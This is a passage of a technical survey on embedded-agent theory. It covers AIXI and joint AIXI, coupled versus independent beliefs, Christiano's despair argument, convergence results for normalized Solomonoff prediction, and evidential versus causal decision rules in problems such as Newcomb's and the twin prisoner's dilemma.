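Pairing any environment with an arbitrary policy, such as coin flips, gives a distribution over histories. But Wyeth and Hutter say the correspondence between environments and history distributions seems to fail when the distributions are only lower semicomputable. The probability of each percept given the history so far is a ratio, like Solomonoff's predictions, so a history distribution can be lower semicomputable while its environment part apparently falls outside AIXI's class of environments. Wyeth and Hutter did not have a clean example of this.

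### Independent and coupled beliefs

An agent that does not know its universe can use a mixture $\rho = \sum_\lambda w_\lambda\lambda$ over candidate universes $\lambda$. The mixture's prediction of the agent's next action is the agent's self-model. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule twice per step, once on the action and once on the percept. In the lever game, pressing a lever can therefore change the weights before the percept arrives, which does not happen in AIXI.

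One way to build such a mixture is to weigh policies and environments separately and multiply the weights. The sum over all pairs then factors:

$$\sum_{\pi,\nu} w_\pi w_\nu\, \nu^\pi = \Big(\sum_\pi w_\pi \pi\Big)\Big(\sum_\nu w_\nu \nu\Big)$$

The map "env" discards the first bracket. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the classes and weights are the universal ones, what remains is AIXI's own mixture, up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI with separate mixtures for its environment and its own policy, assumes this kind of independence.

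The universal joint mixture is Solomonoff's mixture over strings of alternating actions and percepts. Every lower semicomputable policy and environment together produce a lower semicomputable distribution over histories, so the joint mixture contains every such pair and therefore dominates the independent mixture. It can also give a pair more or less weight than the product of the policy's and environment's separate weights, which couples its beliefs about the two.

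An example adapted from Meulemans and colleagues, with the noise level set to 1/10, shows the difference this makes. In universe Zero, each action and each percept is independently 0 with probability 9/10. In universe One, each is independently 1 with probability 9/10. Each universe starts with weight 1/2. The percepts don't depend on the actions within either universe.

Suppose the agent outputs 0. Universe Zero gave that output nine times the probability that universe One did, so its weight rises to 9/10. The probability that the percept is also 0 is then 9/10 × 9/10 + 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.82. The mixture predicts that the percept will probably match the action, although the percept isn't copied from the action in either universe. If we instead split each universe into a policy and an environment, and weight the policies independently of the environments, the percept is 0 with probability 1/2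 whatever the agent does. Applying "env" to the mixture therefore gives a different result from applying it to each universe and then mixing.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling between policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ in a universe $\nu^\pi$ as $\log_2 \frac{w(\nu^\pi)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$. In the example, each universe has weight 1/2 and the product of the separate weights is 1/4, so the coupling is one bit.

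They argue that coupled beliefs suit a world that contains similar agents. Several AI systems may be copies of one base model, or systems with different origins may solve a common problem the same way. An agent's own action is then evidence of what the others will do. If the true universe is like this, coupling can also speed up learning. The upper bound on expected total prediction error depends on the true universe's initial weight. In the example, the bound is one bit with coupled beliefs and two bits with independent ones.

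The drawback is that a universe that pairs a dissimilar policy and environment gets less weight and takes longer to learn. In the example, the mismatched pairs have no weight, so the agent could never learn that it was in one. The limits are also only upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues mention cases in which strongly coupled weights and independent weights produce the same mixture. They prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well on average, but they use the agent's own coupled weights to compute that average, which assumes that the agent is right about which universes are likely.

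An agent with independent beliefs that plans optimally provably behaves exactly like a dualistic agent. Moving the actions into the history therefore doesn't change behaviour by itself, and any difference must come from coupling.

Suppose a dualistic agent's only hypothesis is a single environment defined by the percept predictions of a coupled mixture. Its best policy is then the same as that of an agent that uses the mixture itself. But the dualistic agent is certain of its environment, while the other agent is unsure which universe it is in, so the two may act differently if they explore to reduce their uncertainty.

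Wyeth uses a similar construction to compare the universal mixtures when every program has access to a reflective oracle. In that setting, the conditional probabilities of a universe belong to the same class as the universe itself, so its two parts can be separated and recombined freely. The joint mixture and the independent one then agree on every history up to a constant factor. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded and that an agent with a joint model can learn that it is not, so the choice between them is a matter of initial bias. Wyeth has not proved this agreement for the ordinary mixtures, where a related result suggests the opposite.

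### Christiano's despair argument

If a program already generates the agent's actions, it is unclear what the agent has left to choose. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a version of this problem for AIXI. He expected a physical approximation of AIXI to work out that its body obeys the laws of physics, doubt that its decisions have any effect, and start behaving erratically.

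In Christiano's set-up, the agent runs on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire carries signals in and another carries the agent's output to the world. The laws and the initial state of the universe have a short description. Given that description, it takes another 10,000 bits to specify which signals travel over the two wires. He first supposes that the agent can perform perfect Solomonoff induction, and compares two hypotheses.

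In both models, the agent receives whatever appears on the input wire. Model 1 puts the agent's output on the output wire and applies physical law to everything else. Model 2 applies physical law to everything, including the computer in the box, so it calculates what the computer will send and ignores the output the agent supplies.

Both models predict every percept correctly. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent output something else, and AIXI's planning depends on those predictions. Model 1 has to specify how the agent's output controls the voltage on a particular wire at particular times, which Christiano estimates takes around 10,000 bits. Model 2 therefore gets almost all the weight, and in Model 2 the agent's output has no effect.

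If the agent relied on Model 2 alone, it would have no reason to prefer any action. Christiano thinks other hypotheses, between Models 1 and 2 in length, would give it one. His Model 3 is the same as Model 2 except that the agent receives a large reward if it ever outputs a certain 19-bit string. Adding that exception might take a hundred bits, so Model 3 would still be astronomically more probable than Model 1. The agent would output the string, receive no large reward, and move on to another string that would earn one under a similar hypothesis. Christiano does not claim that the agent would literally do this, only that similarly arbitrary hypotheses would control its behaviour.

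Believing Model 1 would not help either. In Model 1, the output wire carries the agent's choices whatever happens to the computer, so the agent has no reason to protect its hardware. An agent that divides its belief between the two models behaves the same way, since Model 2 adds no preference for any action.

An approximation of AIXI might avoid this because of its limitations. It cannot simulate the world that contains it, so it can check only a few of Model 2's predictions about the output wire. It can easily check Model 1's predictions, because it knows what it has sent. If every unchecked bit counts against a model, the agent could favor Model 1. Christiano doubts that this would last. A competent reasoner would assign some fixed probability to Model 2 being exactly right, without penalizing it for each unchecked bit. The agent might also observe its own circuits at work, and then Model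 1 would add little to what physics already explained.

### Do hypotheses without control matter?

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wyeth replied that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input, so the actions don't add to their complexity penalty. Wyeth thinks Christiano's argument applies mainly when something can corrupt the agent's actions, or to a version of AIXI that applies Solomonoff induction directly to whole histories.

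This reply is strong for exact AIXI. No hypothesis in AIXI's class can compute AIXI's policy, so a program that ignores the agent's output cannot in general work out what that output is. Perfect induction inside a computable universe, which Christiano supposes, is therefore impossible. The reply is weaker for a computable approximation. Physics could then generate the agent's output without any extra instructions, so taking that output as an input would not make the program shorter.

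Wyeth's second reply is that hypotheses without control should cancel out when the agent compares actions. Let $Q_i(a)$ be the expected future reward of action $a$ under Model $i$, and let $w_i$ be that model's weight. The difference between actions $a$ and $b$ is

$$Q(a) - Q(b) = \sum_i w_i\,[\,Q_i(a) - Q_i(b)\,]$$

Model 2 gives both actions the same value, so its term is zero however large its weight. An agent that is 99.9% sure its lever is disconnected should still choose left if it expects the left position to give more reward if the lever is connected.

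Christiano had already accepted that Model 2 drops out of the comparison. His argument rests on the models in between, such as Model 3, which respond to the output in strange ways. One commenter proposed that these cancel too, because for every program that adds reward for a given string, another subtracts the same amount. Christiano considers a complete cancellation "outlandishly unlikely". Nothing in AIXI's definition makes the two programs equally long, and Leike's result about badly chosen universal computers shows that strange hypotheses can determine AIXI's actions if they have enough weight. But that result depends on a universal computer chosen for the purpose, and Christiano doesn't show that an ordinary one would have this effect. Neither Christiano nor the commenter offers a proof about the models in between.

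Another commenter described a station that repeats the agent's output back to it, which is the copying environment again. The commenter argued that "it repeats what I send" is a much simpler hypothesis than a world that ignores the agent and happens to produce the same complicated sequence. Christiano answered that a simulation of the universe includes the agent, so the agent's output appears on the wire without any further assumption. A percept may therefore match an action either because it is a response to the action or because the same process produced both.

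### Choosing which universe to be in

Like Model 2, every hypothesis in a joint model generates the agent's output without taking it as an input. But the cancellation argument no longer applies. A universe can give a fixed prediction of future reward and still affect the choice of action, because the action changes that universe's weight.

Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with universes that involve no chance and an agent that looks one step ahead. The value of an action is

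$$Q_\rho(h,a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h\,a)\,Q_\lambda(h,a)$$

where $w(\lambda \mid h\,a)$ is the weight of universe $\lambda$ after history $h$ and action $a$. Each universe already determines everything the agent will do and receive. Considering action $a$ means setting aside every universe in which the agent does something else, and the best action is the one that leaves the most reward on average among those that remain. Meulemans and colleagues therefore say that such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

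In the example of the two universes, let the percept be a reward. Outputting 1 makes universe One more probable and has an expected reward of 0.82, while outputting 0 has an expected reward of 0.18, so the agent outputs 1. With independent beliefs, both actions would be worth 1/2, so the agent would be indifferent. Within each universe, however, the probability of reward does not depend on the agent's output. Evidential and causal decision rules differ on whether an agent should choose an action for what it indicates as well as for what it causes.

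The agent can't secure a reward just by preferring the universes that contain it. Percepts keep eliminating universes, and if the mixture contains a grain of truth, its predictions converge to those of the true universe. Experience can also distinguish percepts that copy the agent's actions from percepts that share a common source with them. Suppose the agent outputs 1, receives 1, and then outputs 0. A copying universe predicts a percept of 0, while the mixture of Zero and One still predicts 1 with probability 0.82.

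The true universe is also harder to specify than a true environment because it includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's initial weights and planning method. Changing either can change the policy, and therefore the universe the agent is trying to learn. By contrast, a dualistic agent's true environment does not depend on its initial weights.

As for how a choice remains possible at all, the universes are hypotheses about what the agent will do, and the agent does not consult their action parts to select its action. When Meulemans and colleagues define the best policy, they replace the self-model with the policy under evaluation and keep the mixture's percept predictions:

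$$\rho^\pi(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\rho(e_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

The agent then picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter introduced, does this with the universal joint mixture. Here the universes' action parts affect the choice of policy only through the weights.

### Actions the agent does not expect to take

This definition requires a percept prediction after every action, including actions the agent is sure it will never take. If the mixture gives an action probability zero, the prediction after that action is undefined, as in the probabilistic version of the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require $\rho$ to give every finite history a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. This condition is separate from the grain of truth, which concerns only the true universe.

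Including one universe in which all actions and percepts are uniformly random is enough to satisfy the condition. With two actions, two percepts and a weight of 1/100 on that universe, every history of $t$ steps has probability at least $4^{-t}/100$. The universal joint mixture also satisfies the condition.

Giving an action positive probability makes the prediction of its reward well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose a universe in which the agent always outputs 1 and the reward always copies the output has weight 99/100, and the random universe has the remaining 1/100. If the agent considers outputting 0, the first universe is ruled out because it gives that action zero probability. Only the random universe is left, and it predicts a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, even though the reward had copied the output in everything the agent had seen.

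In this case the agent still correctly outputs 1. But if the leftover universes paired an untried action with a low reward, the agent would avoid that action and never discover its true value. Wyeth raises the same concern about an agent that has a joint model, reads its own source code, and becomes nearly certain of its next action. The agent's mixture never gives any finite history probability zero, so the calculation cannot fail outright. Wyeth considers it an open problem, still without a precise formulation, how the agent behaves when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero.

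## Does an agent with a joint model learn its environment?

AIXI's learning guarantee relies on its policy cancelling out, which no longer happens when the hypotheses must also explain the actions. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which plans with the universal mixture over whole histories. They found that certain sequences of actions would stop it from learning even a trivial environment, and that rescaling the mixture fixes this for every deterministic environment.

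### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Let $M$ be Solomonoff's mixture applied to histories. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

$$M(e_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1}a_t)=\frac{w_\lambda\,\lambda(h_{t-1}a_t)}{M(h_{t-1}a_t)}$$

and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. Because actions count as evidence, a universe that reproduces them well can keep a large weight even if it is a poor guide to what follows them.

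The usual convergence theorem would still apply if the hypotheses included the process that generates the history, including joint AIXI's own policy. Meulemans and colleagues expect Leike and Hutter's proofs about AIXI to carry over to joint AIXI, which would make its policy too hard to compute for the hypothesis class to include. Joint AIXI and even a simple environment could then together produce a history that no hypothesis generates.

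Wyeth points out that this alone doesn't prove that learning fails. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, so it may need only good percept predictions, and the percepts still come from an environment in AIXI's class. But Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed that an adversary picks them to spoil the predictions while the environment responds as usual. A positive result under this assumption holds whatever the agent does, but a negative result shows only that some sequence of actions would spoil the predictions.

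### Copied bits

The mathematics comes from a puzzle about prediction that involves no agent. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter described a binary sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits, and Hutter asked whether Solomonoff's mixture would too. The puzzle matters in practice because someone who trains a program to recognize handwritten letters wants it to learn the rule that leads from image to letter, however complicated the source of the images may be.

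In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that on some sequences of this kind, the probability that the mixture $M$ gives to the copied bit does not converge to one. Such a sequence must be incomputable, because otherwise the whole sequence would be one of the hypotheses and the ordinary theorem would apply.

The proof uses programs that print some symbols and then run forever without printing more. Given a number $n$, an algorithm builds a string $z$, starting from the empty string. It approximates $M$ from below, and whenever the estimate for $z$ followed by some bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, it appends the opposite bit to $z$. Each step excludes a continuation with probability above $2^{-n}$, so $z$ eventually stops growing. The two one-bit continuations of the final $z$ together have probability at most $2^{1-n}$.

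The probability of $z$ is much larger, because a short program containing $n$ can carry out the same construction and print $z$. Specifying $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so $M(z)$ is at least about $1/n^2$. For $n = 20$, ignoring constant factors, the bounds are 1/400 for $z$ and 1/524,288 for everything that could follow it. Given $z$, $M$ therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the sequence ending there.

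Lattimore and colleagues joined infinitely many such strings, making each one extreme enough to outweigh everything before it, and then wrote every bit twice. A fixed number of extra instructions turns a program that stops after printing the original string into one that stops between a bit and its copy. At infinitely many places where a copy is due, $M$ therefore assigns at least some fixed positive probability to the output ending there.

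None of the lost probability needs to go to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues report that the probability of the correct bit stays above a positive constant, and someone who always guessed the more probable bit would eventually stop making mistakes. But if we read the lost probability as a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues do, the agent would keep assigning at least some fixed probability to dying right after its next action, whereas AIXI's estimate of that risk tends to zero.

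### From bad predictions to lost dominance

Wyeth and Hutter take the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts, which turns the puzzle into their simple copying environment. If the agent's actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the odd bits of a harmful sequence, joint AIXI's mixture gives the percepts it actually receives the probability

$$\text{env}(M)(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t}M(e_k=a_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

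No factor exceeds one, so good predictions cannot make up for bad ones. If infinitely many factors are 0.9 or lower, the product tends to zero, and it is below 0.00003 after the first hundred of them.

AIXI's mixture $\xi$ contains the copying environment with some weight $w$, so it always gives these percepts a probability of at least $w$. No constant $c$ can then satisfy $\text{env}(M)\ge c\,\xi$ on all histories, so joint AIXI's percept predictions do not dominate AIXI's.

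Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that dominance also fails in the other direction, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes help prediction. The earlier example of universes Zero and One shows how this advantage can grow. Suppose the actions alternate between 0 and 1 and every percept matches its action. The probabilities that the coupled mixture gives successive percepts then alternate between 0.82 and 0.18, while those from independent beliefs alternate between 0.5 and 0.18. After twenty steps, the coupled mixture has given the whole percept sequence about 140 times as much probability as independent beliefs have, and the ratio keeps growing. This doesn't prove the conjecture, since AIXI's mixture also contains the copying environment, which predicts this history perfectly.

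### Rescaling the predictions

Since the trouble comes from missing probability, a natural remedy is to redistribute it. Solomonoff normalization divides each prediction by the sum of the predictions for all possible next symbols:

$$\hat M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{\sum_{b'}M(xb')}$$

For example, if $M$ gives the correct bit probability 0.30, the wrong bit 0.01 and no further bit 0.69, the normalized probability of the correct bit is 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. Leike and Hutter note that $\hat M$ is never smaller than $M$, so it still dominates everything that $M$ dominates. Its predictions are also no harder to compute, since both versions are limit computable. However, a normalized agent can no longer use missing probability to represent its own death.

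Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized predictor $\hat M$ eventually predicts every computable pattern in a sequence, however disorderly the rest is. They were surprised that this result depends on normalization, since most results about Solomonoff induction hold with or without it. Wyeth and Hutter apply the result to percepts and conclude that, for any deterministic environment in AIXI's class and any infinite history it produces, the normalized probability of the next percept tends to one, whatever actions the agent takes.

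The proof bounds the weight of programs that agree with the environment up to some point and then print a wrong percept. A deterministic environment in this class is computable, because one can compute rising lower bounds on the probabilities of the next percept until one of them passes one half. A modified version of each program can therefore compare its output with the environment and halt after its first wrong percept. Changing the last symbol of a halting program's output takes only a fixed number of extra bits. The weight on the wrong percept is thus at most a constant times the weight of programs that print the correct history and then halt.

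Lattimore and colleagues then use a theorem by Steffen Lempp and three co-authors. By this theorem, for any infinite sequence, the share of the weight $M$ gives to the first $n$ symbols that comes from programs printing exactly those symbols and halting tends to zero as $n$ grows. The wrong percept's share therefore tends to zero too.

This argument works only if the environment is deterministic. In the lever game, the better lever pays out three times in four, so neither a payout nor its absence is a wrong percept, and there is no first mistake at which to halt a program. Lattimore and colleagues left the stochastic case open and expected it to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter think a positive result for that case is unlikely, but nobody has proved or refuted one.

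### How fast the normalized mixture learns

Lempp's theorem was unpublished when Lattimore and colleagues relied on it, and it gave no information about speed. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof, so they gave a different one. It covers patterns that a program can check on every string. The earlier result is slightly broader because it also allows rules that are undefined on strings that never occur.

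They analyse a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each build up a probability assignment by raising its values, never lowering them. Alice wins if, along some sequence that follows the pattern, the total probability she puts on pattern-breaking bits becomes too large relative to Bob's probability at the same points. If Alice had to commit to a complete computable distribution in advance, Bob could easily keep this total at or below one. Bob's difficulty is that Alice can keep raising her values after he has committed probability that he can't take back. The universal mixture has the same difficulty because it too can only be approximated from below.

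The error here is the normalized probability of the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that if each error on the patterned bits is raised to some fixed power above one, such as 2, the sum is finite, so the errors tend to zero. The sum of the errors without the power can be infinite, even for copied bits, but it grows slowly, at most roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of bits seen.

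If the errors sum to infinity, the product of the correct predictions goes to zero, so dominance over AIXI's mixture fails even after normalization. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that the repeated drops in unnormalized predictions occur only for some versions of the universal mixture, since two versions need agree only up to a constant factor. But the sum of normalized errors can be infinite for every version, and unnormalized predictions are never higher than normalized ones. The failure of dominance that Wyeth and Hutter found therefore holds for every version, which strengthens their original result.

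Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with two people who are asked whether the sun will someday fail to rise. The first sees only sunrises and random information, and becomes increasingly confident that the sun will always rise. The second also receives a daily message from a black box. For some sequences of messages, the probability the second person assigns to the sun failing the next morning tends to zero, but the probabilities for all future mornings together still imply that it is certain to fail eventually. This is less damaging to an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps, because if the chance of error at each step along the history tends to zero, so does the chance of any error in the next hundred steps.

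The bounds are also much weaker than the usual ones. For a computable sequence with a description of $k$ bits, the errors of Solomonoff's predictor sum to at most about $0.7k$. For a pattern that a $k$-bit program can check, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound on the sum of squared errors grows roughly as $4^k$, and they don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible. They do get a polynomial bound for classification, where each label depends only on the input just before it, if the classifier's running time has a fixed computable bound.

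AIXI's kind of mixture takes the unpredictable symbols as inputs and keeps the sum of errors finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov recommend it whenever it is clear in advance which symbols need predicting. Wyeth and Hutter also conclude that the difficulties of joint AIXI justify Hutter's decision to invent a separate mixture for environments.

### Extracting the environments first

Joint AIXI mixes the universes and then extracts percept predictions from the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter describe an arguably more natural alternative that extracts an environment from each universe and then mixes those:

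$$\xi^{\text{env}}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\lambda w_\lambda\,\text{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Only percepts now change the weights, so if Zero and One were the only universes, the agent's first action would no longer affect the prediction of the next percept.

Unlike joint AIXI's predictions, this mixture dominates AIXI's mixture $\xi$. Combining $\xi$ with a policy of coin flips gives a lower semicomputable distribution over histories, which is therefore one of the universes in the sum. Extracting its environment gives back $\xi$, so the mixture contains $\xi$ with a positive weight. The mixture also dominates joint AIXI's percept predictions, because $M$ is itself one of the universes. An agent that uses this mixture can therefore learn every environment that AIXI can, including stochastic ones, from any sequence of actions.

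The mixture's hypotheses include $\text{env}(M)$, in which actions count as evidence, and environments in which they do not. Wyeth and Hutter call the mixture "rather fascinating" because it gives both kinds some weight but updates those weights only by how well each hypothesis predicts percepts. They don't develop it further. If the sum included only universes that give every history positive probability, every term would be well defined and both dominance arguments would still work.

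### Would joint AIXI choose the harmful actions?

Nobody has shown that joint AIXI ever produces a sequence of actions that prevents its predictions from converging. In the copying environment, it loses a reward each time it outputs 0. If it output 1 at every step from some point on, its history would be computable and its predictions would converge. Its predictions can therefore fail to converge only if it keeps outputting 0 from time to time forever, in an incomputable pattern.

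Such sequences are also rare. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that the ones in their sunrise example have probability zero under every computable distribution, so a black box that flipped coins would almost surely never produce one. But joint AIXI's choices and the harmful sequences depend on the same uncomputable mixture, so this rarity doesn't rule out harmful sequences in joint AIXI's history. Even if the agent predicted its actual history well, it might still choose badly, because planning also requires predictions about actions it doesn't take.

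A little practical evidence comes from *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* (2024), in which Wyeth mentions building an agent that plans with an approximation of the normalized joint mixture and learns to play simple games, though "theoretical justification is missing". The normalization theorem covers the exact mixture in deterministic games, provided the agent's predictions concern the moves it actually makes. The available remedies for games of chance change the mixture more deeply. They either extract the environments first or give every hypothesis access to a reflective oracle, which can bring the agent's own policy into the class.

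## Should an agent's own action count as evidence?

A joint model assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions, which raises a question that doesn't arise for AIXI: when the agent considers an action, should it shift its beliefs towards the universes in which that action was likely? Joint AIXI makes this shift, but the mixture that extracts environments first changes its weights only when a percept arrives.

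MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give an everyday example in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Taking a certain action may lead people to see themselves as a certain type of person, which can change what they expect from others like them, and so which action looks best. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own action should influence its choice in this way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action that would be the best news to learn it had performed. Causal decision theory also lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on the action, but it takes this dependence to be "causal rather than merely evidential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it.

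### Paying for good news

The two theories disagree when the universes Zero and One from earlier start with equal weights. Within each universe, the output and the reward are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.9 in One and 0.1 in Zero.

The evidential rule gives the reward probabilities already worked out, 0.82 after output 1 and 0.18 after output 0. Under the causal rule, the weights stay at 1/2, and the probability of a reward is 0.5 after either output.

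Now suppose output 1 costs 0.1. The evidential agent expects a total of 0.72 from output 1 and 0.18 from output 0, so it outputs 1. It treats output 1 as evidence that it is in the better universe, and this raises its expected total by more than the cost. The causal agent expects 0.4 from output 1 and 0.5 from output 0, since paying lowers the expected total by 0.1 in either universe. It therefore outputs 0.

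### Three update rules

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how an agent that acts repeatedly would choose under each theory. Their model has a hidden state $s$, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its actions and its percepts. In a joint model, the hidden state is the identity of the true universe. For a single decision, the hidden state has probability $P(s)$, the action has probability $P(a\mid s)$, and the percept has probability $P(e\mid s,a)$. The product of these three is the joint probability of the state, action and percept.

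The evidential rule conditions on the action, so the agent's belief about the hidden state becomes $P(s\mid a)$. The causal rule treats the action as an intervention, written do($a$), an operation from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. The intervention deletes the factor $P(a\mid s)$ and sets the action directly, so the belief stays at $P(s)$.

With many steps, the evidential rule has two versions. The agent can condition on its next action alone, or on everything it plans to do up to the end of its life at step $m$. The predictions for the next percept, written for universes $\lambda$, are as follows.

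Action-evidential:

$$\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1}a_t)\;\lambda(e_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t)$$

Policy-evidential, where $\pi_{t:m}$ is the policy from now until the end:

$$\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1},\pi_{t:m})\;\lambda(e_t\mid h_{t-1},\pi_{t:m})$$

Causal:

$$\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h_{t-1})\;\lambda(e_t\mid h_{t-1}a_t)$$

If the agent plans to output 1 three times in a row, the policy-evidential rule counts all three outputs as evidence before the first one happens. The weight of One rises to about 0.999 and the probability of the first reward to 0.90, compared with 0.82 under the action-evidential rule. The causal rule has no separate policy version, because future interventions provide no evidence either. Everitt and colleagues proved that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action.

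Joint AIXI uses the action-evidential rule. Wyeth and Hutter call this "somewhat short-sighted" because the agent plans ahead but does not condition on the decisions it intends to make.

The causal formula conditions on the history $h_{t-1}$, which contains the agent's past actions. An action therefore doesn't count as evidence while the agent is choosing it, but does one step later. This means the result can depend on when the reward arrives. If the reward in the example arrived one step after the output, with a blank percept in between, the output would already be part of the history when the agent's plan reached the reward. The formula would then give 0.82, the same value as the evidential rule. Meulemans and colleagues describe a stricter causal rule, under which only percepts change the weights, and actions, past or future, never do.

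The causal rule also depends on how the modeller divides the uncertainty. The modeller can replace Zero and One with a single universe in which the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the percept matches it with probability 0.82. On the first step, this universe gives every action and percept the same probability as the mixture did. The evidential prediction is unchanged, but the causal prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82 because no hidden state remains for the action to be evidence about. Everitt and colleagues say that the question of a general principle for what belongs in the hidden state is still open. The problem is hard to avoid in a universal class, since the mixture $M$ is itself one of its universes.

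### A loss in every universe

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that causal decision theory is wrong because it ignores what an action is evidence of while the agent is choosing, even though that evidence matters for later decisions. He concludes that some sequences of choices guarantee a loss for an agent who follows the theory.

A pair of bets on Zero and One shows how this can happen (leaving the rewards aside). Output 1 carries a bet that pays 1.2 if the universe is Zero but loses 1 if it is One. Output 0 carries no bet. At even odds the bet has an expected value of 0.1, so the causal agent outputs 1. It then gives One a weight of 0.9. It accepts a second bet, which pays 0.8 in One and loses 1.4 in Zero, because at the new weight the expected value is 0.58. Together the two bets lose 0.2 in either universe.

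An evidential agent would refuse the first bet, which it values at −0.78. An agent that never updates on actions would take the first and refuse the second. A causal agent that foresaw the second bet could also refuse the first, so only an agent that takes its bets one at a time falls into this trap. Ahmed traces the mistake to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the actions they are considering, which hides connections an outside observer can see.

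### Boxes and kittens

Everitt and colleagues programmed all three rules and ran them on problems adapted from philosophy, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds \$1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The evidential agents take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. The causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the box.

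In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and makes them feel ill. The agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant but evidence of infection, so the evidential agents refrain. The causal agent pets the kitten because petting does not cause the disease.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
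| Newcomb, with the option of paying \$300,000 in advance for a contract that fines the agent \$2,000 for taking both | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| Newcomb, with the option of looking into the opaque box first | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
| Toxoplasmosis, with the option of paying a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it | doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | doctor, pets |

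The causal agent buys the contract only if it can do so before the prediction, while it can still influence the predictor. The evidential agents avoid looking into the box because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. In the doctor problem, the policy-evidential agent reasons that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. It takes this as a sign of good health and saves the fee, although it may never meet a kitten.

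Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer, because the causal rule obtains less utility in the Newcomb problems and the evidential rules obtain less in the toxoplasmosis problems. Yet their formal versions of the two basic problems have the same structure. In both, a hidden state influences the action and the payoff, and the action does not influence the hidden state. The causal graph therefore does not show why taking only one box seems wise while avoiding the kitten seems foolish.

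### A game against a copy

The strongest case for treating actions as evidence is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent has proof that its opponent runs the same decision procedure.

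A causal agent assigns some probability $q$ to the twin cooperating and keeps it fixed while comparing its options. Cooperating has expected value $2q$ and defecting has expected value $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $q$ is, so both twins defect and each gets 1.

An evidential agent estimates how likely the twin is to make the same move. If that probability is $s$ whichever move the agent makes, cooperating is worth $2s$ and defecting is worth $s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$, so cooperating is better when $s$ exceeds 3/4. For an exact copy, $s$ is 1, so both twins cooperate and get 2 each. The coupling between Zero and One would also make cooperating better. If a percept of 1 meant that the other player cooperated, $s$ would be 0.82, and cooperating would be worth 1.64, compared with 1.36 for defecting.

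Meulemans and colleagues also consider twins who don't know that they are twins. They play many rounds, but in each round they care only about the current payoff. Each gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's policy is a separate draw from the same distribution. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects for the first $k$ rounds against a defector. One draw accounts for both players if they are copies, so $k$ rounds of mutual defection have probability $m_k$ under the first hypothesis and $m_k^2$ under the second. The weight on the copy hypothesis is then

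$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

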